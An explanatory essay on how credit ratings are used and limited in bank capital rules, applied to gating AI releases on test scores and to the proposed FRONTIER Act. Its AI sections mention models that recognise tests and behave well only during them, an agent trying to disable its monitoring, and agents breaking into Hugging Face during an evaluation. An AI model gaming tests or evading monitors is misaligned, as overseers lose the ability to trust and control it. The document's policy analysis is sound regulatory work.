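A bond with a 1 percent chance of default, in which its holders would lose 90 percent of their money, has an expected loss of 0.9 percent. So does a bond with a 3 percent chance of default and a 30 percent loss. An agency that grades expected loss would give both bonds the same rating, while an agency that grades only the chance of default would rate the first one higher. Two agencies can therefore rate the same bond differently without either being wrong.

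S&P Global Ratings (2009) describes its grades as relative rankings of creditworthiness, not measures of absolute default probability, and counts recovery and payment priority as part of creditworthiness. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* also calls its grades opinions of relative credit risk. A capital rule, however, attaches a fixed percentage to each grade, which works only if an A represents about the same risk this year as it did ten years ago.

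According to Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2025), credit ratings "do not directly address any risk other than credit risk". They omit market-price risk, for example. Suppose a borrower with perfect credit sells a ten-year bond that pays 3 percent interest a year, at a price of 100. If market interest rates then rise to 5 percent, buyers will pay only about 84.6 for the bond. The borrower will still repay in full and keep its rating, but a bank that has to sell the bond early will lose about 15 percent.

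Credit ratings also omit liquidity risk, the chance that a holder can't sell quickly at a fair price or raise cash when needed. Silicon Valley Bank ran into both problems in March 2023. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its government-backed bonds, which carried little credit risk, and the bank failed when depositors demanded their money faster than it could raise cash.

Even on credit risk, a rating is an opinion based largely on what the borrower discloses. S&P Global Ratings (2025) warns that it does not audit the information it receives or promise to verify it.

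### How ratings became permissions

Some rules use ratings to restrict what an investor may hold. For example, many pension funds and money market funds may hold only investment-grade securities (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Other rules let the investor hold almost anything but require more capital for lower-rated holdings. Capital is money, mainly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

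The main capital rules for banks come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators whose standards take effect when countries write them into their own law. For each loan, the calculation is

capital = loan × risk weight × capital ratio

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* sets these risk weights for loans to companies, in countries that allow ratings. The last column uses the minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, before any extra buffers.

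| Borrower's rating | Risk weight | Capital for a loan of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | 1.6 million |
| A+ to A− | 50% | 4 million |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 75% | 6 million |
| BB+ to BB− | 100% | 8 million |
| Below BB− | 150% | 12 million |
| No rating | 100% | 8 million |

If the borrower is downgraded from BBB+ to BBB−, the bank needs no more capital. After a further one-step downgrade to BB+, the bank needs another 2 million in capital, and a fund limited to investment grade may have to sell the borrower's debt. Borrowers near that boundary therefore have a strong reason to want a rating above it, even though the difference in risk may be slight.

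The Basel framework uses other rules to address risks that credit ratings omit. Banks must hold capital against changes in market prices and keep enough easily sold assets to get through 30 days of heavy withdrawals. But these rules help only the banks they cover, and American regulators had exempted Silicon Valley Bank from the liquidity rule.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

The agencies' worst failure concerned credit risk, the one risk their ratings address. In the years before the financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments in layers called tranches. The junior tranches took the first losses, so the senior ones looked very safe even when many of the borrowers were risky.

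The safety of a senior tranche depends on whether homeowners default together. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a housing crash. Each loan has a 30 percent chance of default in a crash and a 2.2 percent chance otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 5 percent, but the senior tranche now loses money almost 10 percent of the time. An analyst could estimate every loan's default risk correctly and still give the top grade to a tranche that is too risky for it.

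From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, according to the 2011 report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. It later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given that grade in 2006. The Basel Committee now requires agencies that rate such products to publish, free of charge, their analysis of losses and how sensitive each rating is to its assumptions. In the example above, this would have let an outsider see how much depended on the assumption of independence.

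Capital rules also created demand for products that banks bought mainly to reduce the capital they had to hold. A bank could hold less capital against a risky asset if a highly rated company insured it. According to the Office of Financial Research, a US government research body, the insurer AIG reported in 2007 that it had sold $379 billion of such protection to provide "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". When the mortgage products collapsed, the agencies downgraded AIG too, and the government intervened before its rating could fall to junk. The banks' capital had depended on AIG's rating, which was likely to fail at the same time as the ratings of the mortgage products.

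### How regulatory use can inflate ratings

Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings and prefer good ones. Agencies have a reason not to inflate ratings, because investors stop trusting those that do. Regulation can weaken that reason by making a good rating valuable even when nobody believes it.

Suppose an agency has 100 bonds to rate and 60 of them are good. It can investigate them all at a total cost of 20 and give the top grade only to the good ones. Investors trust the grade, so each good borrower will pay 1 for it. Alternatively, the agency can give all 100 the top grade without looking. Investors see through this, and the grade is worth nothing to them. If regulation makes a top grade worth a further r to any borrower that has one, the agency's profits are

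profit from investigating = 60 × (1 + r) − 20

profit from inflating = 100 × r

| Regulatory value of a top grade (r) | Profit from investigating | Profit from inflating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 160 | 200 |

The agency does better by inflating ratings when the value is above 1. The investors in this example know the ratings are inflated, but the rule still fails because it lets banks hold too little capital against 40 bad bonds.

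These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013). In its model, rules that favour highly rated securities always increase the number of such securities, but can make ratings either more or less informative. A modest advantage may encourage careful work, for instance if closer study would let the agency give the top grade to more borrowers. Once the advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and helps its clients get around the rule. A regulator that can't make agencies more honest could still limit rating inflation by reducing the advantage that a high rating brings.

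Ratings can become too favourable even if every agency is honest. Lee and Schantl (2017) describe "ratings shopping", in which a company sees its rating privately before deciding whether to buy it. Suppose three agencies make independent errors that follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of one notch (the step from A to A−, for example). If the company publishes only the best of the three ratings, that rating will be about 0.85 notches too high on average.

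Many policymakers hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the typical American industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, they could compare how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed across industries.

Where Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies' grades rose and explained bond yields less well. S&P's grades also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

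Companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch did well, which counts against the explanation that default there was harder for anyone to predict. S&P and Moody's also rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch did, so borrowers weren't simply replacing a harsh agency with Fitch. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation may have mattered less to the older agencies once they expected to share future profits with a rival. Defaults are also rare and slow to occur, so an inflated rating can go unnoticed for years.

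Competition may not always have this effect. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher grades after Fitch gained market share but lower grades after the smaller agency DBRS did. The paper also reports that regulatory pressure weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate grades to win business.

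### Ratings that cover only part of a debt

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* requires an external rating to reflect the full credit risk on everything the borrower owes the bank. If the bank is owed both principal (the sum it lent) and interest, a rating that covers only the principal is not enough.

S&P adds the suffix "p" to ratings that cover only the principal, because some products promise to return the investor's money safely but pay interest that depends on something riskier. A bank that is owed both principal and interest cannot treat an AAAp rating as an AAA.

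Several other Basel rules keep a good rating from spreading to debts it does not cover:

- A rating for a limited class of debts, such as deposits, counts only for debts in that class.
- A rating for one company in a group does not count for the others.
- A rating for a short-term debt cannot lower the risk weight of an unrated long-term one.
- A good rating on one of a company's debts helps an unrated loan only if the loan ranks equally with that debt, or ahead of it, in a bankruptcy.

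Regulators extend bad ratings to a borrower's unrated loans more readily than good ratings. If a short-term debt is rated poorly enough to receive a 150 percent risk weight, the bank must generally apply that weight to all its unrated loans to that borrower, including long-term loans.

S&P once added an "r" to the ratings of securities with extraordinary risks, particularly market risks, that the credit rating did not cover. A security could therefore be rated AAAr, meaning that it was almost certain to pay what it owed under its terms but could still lose its owner a lot of money.

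S&P Global Ratings stopped using the "r" suffix for most securities in June 2000 and for the rest, mainly structured products such as mortgage securities, in November 2002. S&P acknowledges in its definition that the absence of an "r" did not mean the absence of extraordinary risks, but an investor used to seeing the suffix could easily assume that a plain AAA had passed some check for market risk. The "p" suffix is easier to interpret because it describes exactly which payments the rating covers, whereas the "r" depended on somebody at S&P noticing an unusual danger.

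S&P has also used suffixes to show how much work went into a rating. Until 2001, a "q" marked ratings based solely on quantitative analysis of public data. Until the mid-2010s, a "pi" marked ratings analysts based on public information without in-depth meetings with management. A "prelim" suffix, still in use, marks a rating that may change once S&P sees the final documents.

### Loans without a rating

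Countries that use ratings give loans to unrated companies a 100 percent risk weight, with an exception for smaller companies. This default is strict compared with most ratings. A company that expects an A can get rated to cut its bank's capital requirement on a loan of 100 million from 8 million to 4 million.

The weakest companies and their banks are better off without a rating, because a rating below BB− would raise the requirement from the default to 12 million. The Basel Committee limits this advantage by applying a poor rating on one of a borrower's debts to its unrated loans that rank equally with or behind that debt. This rule does not cover companies with no ratings at all, for which the only protection is the bank's own analysis.

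The rule for unrated banks is better designed in this respect. A bank that lends to another bank must put the borrower in grade A, B or C, with basic risk weights of 40, 75 and 150 percent. To get an A, the borrower must meet its regulator's published minimum requirements and buffers. If those are not public, the lender can't give it an A, even if the borrower's finances are excellent. If the minimum requirements themselves are not public, the lender must give it a C. The borrower therefore gains nothing when this information is not disclosed.

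### When ratings conflict

Under the Basel rule, a bank that has only one rating uses it. If the bank has two ratings that imply different risk weights, it uses the higher weight. If it has three or more, it takes the two lowest weights and applies the higher of those two.

Suppose three agencies' ratings imply risk weights of 50, 75 and 100 percent. The bank uses the higher of the two lowest weights, which is 75 percent. On a loan of 100 million, the risk-weighted amount is 75 million, and the bank needs 8 percent of that, or 6 million, in capital. It would need 4 million under the most favourable rating and 8 million under the least favourable.

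An average would also give 75 percent here, but only by coincidence. If the harshest agency's rating implied 150 percent instead of 100, the average would rise to about 92 percent while the Basel result would stay at 75. The rule protects the bank from one unusually harsh rating, even when the agency that gave it is the only one to have noticed a problem.

The rule is strict with two ratings and becomes more lenient as more are added. Suppose the right weight for a loan is 75 percent, and each agency's rating independently implies a weight of 50 percent a quarter of the time, 75 percent half the time and 100 percent a quarter of the time.

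| Number of ratings | Average risk weight under the Basel rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 5 | 66% |

Once a loan has two ratings, an additional rating can lower its risk weight but cannot raise it. A borrower whose first two ratings disagree therefore has an incentive to buy a third. The effect is smaller in practice because agencies tend to make similar judgements and few borrowers have more than three ratings.

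The Basel Committee forbids banks to "cherry-pick" ratings. A bank must choose its agencies and use their ratings consistently, both for calculating capital and for managing its own risks. It can't switch between Moody's and Fitch from loan to loan to get the more favorable rating. The rule applies only to banks, so borrowers can still choose which agencies to hire.

Adding a third rating can change how a bond is classified. Until July 2005, a bond index published by the investment bank Lehman Brothers classified each bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings. If one agency rated a bond BB+ and the other rated it BBB−, the index classified it as junk. Lehman then added Fitch and began to use the middle of the three ratings, so a BBB− from Fitch would make the same bond investment grade.

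### The bank's own analysis

Banks must also analyse their borrowers themselves, when they make a loan and at least once a year afterwards. If the analysis shows more risk than the rating implies, the bank must move the loan up by at least one band in the table of risk weights. A favourable analysis cannot lower the weight. For example, a bank that finds hidden problems at an A-rated company must use a weight of at least 75 percent instead of 50, which raises the required capital on a loan of 100 million from 4 million to at least 6 million.

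The one-way rule prevents a bank from using its own analysis to lower its requirement, and it reduces the damage from a rating that is too high. But it also discourages the bank from looking hard for problems, since in this example finding one would cost it 2 million. The Basel Committee therefore requires banks to show their supervisors that the analysis is adequate, and tells supervisors to act if it isn't. How well this works depends on whether supervisors can spot an analysis written to agree with the rating.

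Earlier Basel wording let banks use agencies' ratings to determine risk weights. The current text adds that they may do so "as a starting point". This part of the rules still requires banks to assess creditworthiness. That assessment can correct a poor judgement about default, but the rating still does not measure liquidity or market-price risk.

Supervisors also check the agencies. Before they recognise an agency's method for a market segment, the agency must have had the method in place, with rigorous testing against past results, for at least a year and preferably three. It must publish how often borrowers in each grade have defaulted. It must also disclose who pays it, any client that provides 10 percent or more of its annual revenue, and whether it gave a borrower a preliminary indication of a rating before being hired.

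Under the guidelines in the Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026), supervisors compare each agency's default record with benchmarks to decide which risk weight each of its grades receives. An agency whose A-rated borrowers default too often can lose the favourable weight for its A grade. This addresses inflated ratings directly, although a supervisor may need years of default data to detect them. New kinds of securities, such as the mortgage products of the early 2000s, have no long record to compare.

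### European duties

The European Union kept ratings in its bank capital rules, but in 2013 it amended its regulation on rating agencies to add duties for those who use and buy ratings. Banks, insurers, investment funds and other financial institutions must make their own credit risk assessments and may not rely solely or mechanically on ratings. This requirement covers many investors that the Basel rules do not, but the regulation sets no formula for meeting it. If a fund's assessments always agree with the agency's ratings, a regulator would have to read them to tell whether the fund is complying or only producing paperwork.

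The amendment also requires anyone who commissions a rating for a structured product to hire at least two agencies, which must work independently of each other. The mortgage example shows why the rule singles out these products, since changing a single assumption raised the chance of loss from one in 50 million to almost one in ten. A second agency might make a different assumption, but it might also use the same model of the housing market as the first, in which case its rating would add little information.

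Requiring two ratings makes ratings shopping harder but does not end it. If a seller picks the highest two of three honest ratings and investors go by the lower one, the rating they use is the middle of the three, which is right on average. If the seller can pick the highest two of five, the lower one is about half a notch too high on average, under the same assumption about errors as before.

### Removing ratings from American rules

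The United States went further in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. Section 939A required every federal agency to find where its regulations relied on credit ratings, remove those references and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. Section 939 did the same for references to ratings in the text of laws. The Federal Reserve's *Report on Credit Ratings* (2011) lists the references in its own regulations.

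Most of the replacements returned responsibility for judging credit risk to the regulated firm. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, changed its rules on the securities that banks may buy. A bank must now verify for itself that a security has a low risk of default and will pay in full and on time, according to American Banker's *FDIC Signals Flexibility in Exams That Look Past Credit Ratings*. The rules kept the term "investment grade", but it no longer meant a particular grade from an agency.

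Firms can still use ratings if they justify doing so, but regulators can reject the justification, according to JD Supra's summary of a government study. In other cases, regulators supplied a model to use instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted new rules for brokers' finances in a 2014 release, but it did not replace the ratings in its rules against market manipulation until June 2023, almost 13 years after the Act. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, said the new standard relied on credit risk models and aimed to minimise evasion and manipulation.

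The ban also delayed America's adoption of stricter capital rules for securitised assets, which international regulators had agreed in 2009, because those rules depended on ratings. HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule* traced the delay to 24 lines in an 848-page law. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) attributes the form of the American reforms partly to the difficulty of finding a valid alternative to ratings that everyone would accept.

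The Basel framework includes a cruder standard for countries that bar the use of credit ratings. Companies that the bank itself judges to be investment grade, and that have securities on a recognised exchange, get a risk weight of 65 percent. Most others get 100 percent. On a loan of 100 million to an AAA-rated company, the capital requirement rises from 1.6 million under the ratings-based standard to 5.2 million. For a company rated below BB−, it falls from 12 million to 8 million. Inflated ratings can't lower capital requirements under this standard, but banks have less reason to avoid the riskiest borrowers.

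Mollengarden, writing in a Yale law journal, argues that Section 939A did not fit the problem Congress wanted to solve. Congress worried that investors relied too much on ratings, but the section removed references to ratings from regulations. Investors can still use ratings in fund mandates, indexes and private contracts, where no federal rule ever required them.

### What followed the reforms

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no evidence that they became more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning low ratings for borrowers that did not default. Their downgrades also gave investors less information. Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting their reputations, since an agency attracts less blame for being too harsh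 than for missing a default.

This finding is weak evidence about Section 939A in particular, because the Act changed several things at once. Dimitrov and colleagues stress that it also significantly increased the agencies' legal liability, which alone could make them more cautious. The caution hurt borrowers. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) estimates that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated ones, apparently because another downgrade would have been so expensive.

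Ratings of American state governments moved the other way. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) reports that after the Act, S&P's ratings of states were higher and changed less often, and the states' bond yields were lower. Economic recovery and differences between states and companies make it hard to attribute either trend to the law with much confidence, but together they show that the reform did not make every rating harsher.

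There is better evidence that removing ratings reduced the demand for convenient ones. *The Game Changer* examined companies close to the boundary between investment grade and junk, where a third rating is most useful. These companies were less likely to seek one after the Act. When S&P and Moody's disagreed about which side of the boundary a company was on, the third rating had a much weaker effect than before on the interest rate investors demanded. There would have been less reason for this effect to shrink if investors had valued the third rating only as information about the company.

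Whether regulators should remove ratings from their rules depends on how bad the ratings are. In a model by Efing, truthful ratings let a regulator restrain risky banks without restraining safe ones, which a uniform capital requirement cannot do. If an agency colludes with the banks it rates, the uniform requirement is better. The largest benefit comes from keeping ratings in the rules and disciplining the agencies. This favours the Basel approach over the American one, provided that supervisors can discipline the agencies.

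The most detailed evidence on replacing ratings comes from insurance. In 2009, state regulators stopped using ratings to set how much capital insurers must hold against mortgage securities, and began using estimates of each security's expected loss. These estimates were probably better informed than the discredited ratings. But Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, found that the new system required enough capital to cover expected losses but not enough to cover worse outcomes.

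As a simplified example, suppose an insurer values a security at 70 in its accounts, and analysts expect it to pay 75 on average. Judged by that average, the security needs hardly any capital, because no loss is expected. But if there is a one in four chance that it will pay only 45, the insurer could easily lose 25, which is the kind of loss a capital buffer exists to absorb.

By 2012 the capital requirement for insurers' mortgage securities was $3.73 billion, when it would have been $19.36 billion under the old system. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, found that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, especially if they were short of money. According to an earlier version of the paper, mortgage securities made up 40 percent of the industry's high-yield assets by 2015, mainly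 because insurers had kept poorly rated ones they already owned.

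## Applying the credit-rating safeguards to AI thresholds

The financial safeguards limited how much a good credit rating could justify, although the ratings remained incomplete. A regulator could limit what an AI test score justifies in much the same way. Five of the safeguards apply fairly directly to AI thresholds.

| Safeguard in finance | Equivalent rule for AI |
|---|---|
| A suffix shows that a rating covers only part of a debt | The permit names the hazards that nobody tested |
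| Unrated loans get a standard risk weight | An untested hazard means restricted access |
| If two ratings conflict, the higher risk weight applies | If two tests conflict, the stricter result applies |
| A bank's own analysis can raise a risk weight but not lower it | Other evidence can tighten a decision but not excuse a failed test |
| American law removed ratings from federal rules | The score is one piece of evidence under a general standard |

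### Naming what nobody tested

Listing the untested hazards beside the score takes almost no work. The permit for the drug-trial assistant would list harmful requests in chat as "passed" and actions through tools as "not tested". A customer who planned to connect the assistant to a database would know that the test hadn't covered that use.

The regulator should publish one list of hazards and require an entry for each. Otherwise customers could mistake a missing entry for a clean result, as investors could with S&P's old "r" suffix. The list would not prevent this mistake for hazards that nobody has thought of.

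Each entry should also give the test conditions, such as the language, the tools and whether the safeguards were on. Under the Basel rules, a rating for one company in a group does not count for the others. Likewise, a pass for a chat model should not count for an agent built on it.

Customers can ignore a label, and the people a system harms are often not its customers. The list therefore has to affect what the developer may do.

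### Restricted access as the default

If a hazard has no accepted test, the regulator can treat the system as unproven on that hazard and allow only a limited release. This default needs careful drafting, because a developer may prefer no result to a bad one.

Suppose full release is worth 100 to a developer, restricted release 20 and no release 0. If failing a test blocks release but untested models can still get restricted release, a developer with a 10 percent chance of passing expects 10 from taking the test and gets 20 by avoiding it. Only developers who think their chance of passing is above 20 percent would take the test, so the most dangerous models would stay untested. The regulator can prevent this by counting a refusal to take an accepted test as a failure. Restricted release is then available only where no accepted test exists.

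The default also gives developers a reason to pay for the missing test, which could be worth 80 to them in this example, but it gives them just as much reason to lobby for a weak one. Before accepting a test, a regulator could have researchers deliberately build models with the fault and check whether the test detects it.

The right restriction depends on the hazard. For misuse, limiting a model to vetted customers lowers N in the expected-harm formula (N × P × h), because most would-be attackers can't get access. This helps less with loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself and a single copy with broad permissions might be enough to cause the harm. Restrictions for that hazard should limit the model's tools, its permissions and how long it can run without a person checking.

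### Two tests and the stricter result

Suppose a test wrongly passes 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. If further tests are equally good and make their mistakes independently, the results depend on how the regulator combines them:

| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% |
| Pass both of two | 4% | 19% |
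| Pass two of three | 10% | 3% |
| Pass all three | 0.8% | 27% |

The Basel rule for three ratings resembles requiring a model to pass two of three tests, because one harsh agency can't raise the risk weight alone. That is a sensible compromise for a corporate loan. For a hazard that could kill thousands of people, a regulator would probably accept more false alarms and require a pass on every test. It could reduce the effect on safe models by restricting models with conflicting results while someone investigates, instead of banning them.

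It is hard to make two tests err independently. Suppose 20 percent of dangerous models wrongly pass a test, and half of those would pass any test because they can recognise one and behave well in it. Requiring two passes then lets through about 11 percent of dangerous models, rather than the 4 percent expected if the errors were independent, and adding more tests of the same kind would never bring the figure below 10 percent. A second test helps most when it uses a different method, such as examining records of real use or the model's internal workings.

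The developer must also report every test it commissions. Otherwise it could pay for five tests and submit the best two, as a bond issuer can with ratings.

### Evidence that can only tighten

An incident report, a successful attack by outside researchers or a worrying pattern in the logs should be grounds for restricting a model, even if it passed its tests. The developer's own assurances should not be grounds for releasing a model that failed, because the developer controls most of the evidence besides the test results and can produce a reassuring report far more easily than a better model.

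If a developer's own findings can only tighten its deployment limits, it has less reason to look for faults, just as a bank has less reason to analyse its risks when the analysis can only raise its capital requirement. A developer that looks hard for faults will find some and face tighter limits than a rival that doesn't look. A regulator can offset this by penalising concealment much more heavily than the faults themselves, and by giving outside researchers access so that finding faults doesn't depend on the developer.

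Sometimes a test is faulty, as when a setup error made one of AISI's cyber tests impossible to solve. No rule should hold a model to such a result. The developer should challenge the test rather than argue for an exception for one model, which would bring back the leniency that the rule is meant to prevent. If the challenge succeeds, the regulator withdraws the test for every model and runs a corrected one.

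The rule suits safeguard tests better than capability tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists, but in the laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better at the core tasks than those without it. A regulator could reasonably relax some duties triggered by a capability score if a large trial of that kind found the same result, although this trial was too small to justify doing so.

### Making the tests harder to game

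The credit-rating safeguards mostly limit the damage from a score that is too high. Four other measures make it harder to get such a score or to keep the benefit of one.

A regulator could keep a test's current questions secret and still make the test more open to outsiders than the NSA's cyber benchmark by publishing the list of hazards, the number of questions on each, the scoring rule and all retired questions. A developer that hosts its own model during the test can record every question, so the tester needs to run the model on its own machines or use each question in only one test.

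Rotating questions can reveal memorisation as well as prevent it. Suppose a model answers 96 percent of 500 old questions acceptably but only 90 percent of 500 new ones. If the two sets are equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. To check whether they are equally hard, the tester can give both sets to models that could not have seen either. Secrecy and rotation don't help if a model can tell that unfamiliar questions are a test.

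A minimum score for each hazard prevents a good result on slurs from making up for a bad one on nerve agents, provided the test has enough questions on each hazard.

Checks after release use real requests, which avoids some of the problems of artificial tests. If an agent does something dangerous in one session out of 100,000, a random sample of 300,000 sessions has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such session. Popular services produce that many sessions quickly. But someone still has to recognise the dangerous act in the records, and reading users' sessions intrudes on their privacy.

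These checks have little value unless the regulator can also withdraw permission. It can do so for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it cannot recall one whose parameters are public, so the evidence before such a release has to be stronger.

### One decision under two rules

Suppose a developer applies to release a new model. It has passed two cyber tests and two biology tests with its safeguards on, and there is no accepted test for loss of control. A simple gate that requires only the cyber and biology tests would let the developer release the model in any form. The amended rule gives a different answer for each use:

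| Proposed use | Simple gate | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat service without tools | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent that works in a customer's files and software | Allowed | Vetted customers only, with limited permissions, full logs and human approval for irreversible actions |
| Agent that manages servers or helps train other models | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Publication of the model's parameters | Allowed | Not allowed |

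The chat service goes ahead because a model without tools has few ways to escape human control, though it could still manipulate its users. The agent gets a six-month permit. If its logs show that it tried to disable its monitoring, the regulator can tighten the limits at once. If researchers develop a credible test for loss of control and the model passes it twice, the regulator can loosen them in stages, but the developer's assurance that the model is trustworthy is not grounds for changing them.

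The benefit of restricting the agent depends on how often a session leads to a serious loss of control, which nobody knows. Suppose full release would mean a million agent sessions a day and the restricted permit allows 10,000. If one session in 100 million leads to a serious loss of control, full release would produce between three and four such events a year, and restricted release about one every 27 years. If the true rate is one in a million, even the restricted agent would produce between three and four a year. The limits on permissions should make each event less severe, and the logs should reveal the problem sooner. But customers without access lose the benefit of 99 percent of the sessions, with no gain in safety if the model was safe all along.

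A deployment rule also doesn't cover a developer's internal use of the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident, has the same gap. It excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

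### Who tests and who pays

Developers could choose and pay their own verifiers, the outside bodies that examine a developer or its models, much as borrowers pay rating agencies. This would give verifiers an incentive to be lenient, which may be stronger in AI because there are so few clients.

Suppose a verifier has three clients that each pay $10 million a year, and it would lose one of them by issuing a harsh report. A lenient report keeps the client but risks the verifier's licence, and with it all $30 million. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence is more than one in three. With 30 such clients, that threshold would fall to one in 30. The Basel rules require a rating agency to disclose any client that provides 10 percent or more of its revenue. A verifier with fewer than ten clients will always have at least one client that large.

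A regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the verifiers itself. Developers could then no longer look for a favourable verifier, and verifiers would not need to please developers to get work. But assigned verifiers would have less reason to improve their methods, and a poor one would keep getting work until the regulator noticed.

Governments can also do the testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before release. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed going further and licensing AI companies much as the government licenses national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters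 for AI Companies* (2026), high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, but the proposal is an outline and doesn't define "AI company". Public testers have no clients to lose, but they need enough skilled staff to keep up with every release, and they answer to politicians who may want a particular model approved or blocked.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, combines private verifiers with a legal standard that contains no score. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it on 23 July. Developers would have to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more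 than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

The duties grow with the developer's size. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release one. The verifier requirement applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. For those companies, the process has five main steps:

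1. A would-be verifier gives the Commerce Department a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods. An under secretary licenses it only if every part of the plan is adequate and the verifier is independent of the industry.
2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. It must describe any limits on its access.
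4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable 90-day periods on a full finding. An order can apply to particular users, purposes or missing safeguards, so it could impose limits like those in the worked example. It can also cover development and internal use, which a deployment gate does not.

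The bill treats the score much as American banking law now treats credit ratings. A verifier can use any benchmark it can justify, but no result guarantees approval. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can sharpen their methods while a test written into law would go out of date. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. It must also do so if models the verifier verified turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

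Developers do not need safety approval before releasing a model. A developer can launch a model the day after one report and wait almost six months for the next, although the verifier must send a supplementary report within seven days if it concludes that its earlier findings no longer hold. At the pace AISI measured in February, the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months.

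The bill also provides few powers to act after a critical report but before an emergency. It penalises a developer that doesn't respond to its verifier, but not one that responds and rejects the advice. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The bill doesn't do much to prevent shopping for a lenient verifier either. A developer needs only one verifier and chooses it from the licensed list. The bill forbids result-dependent payment for a separate annual audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework, but it leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations. It also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Immunity may attract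 firms that would otherwise fear that one mistake could ruin them, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work.

Critics have focused on other parts of the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation called it an improvement on an earlier draft but objected that it would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. Industry critics disliked the earlier draft's auditing and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

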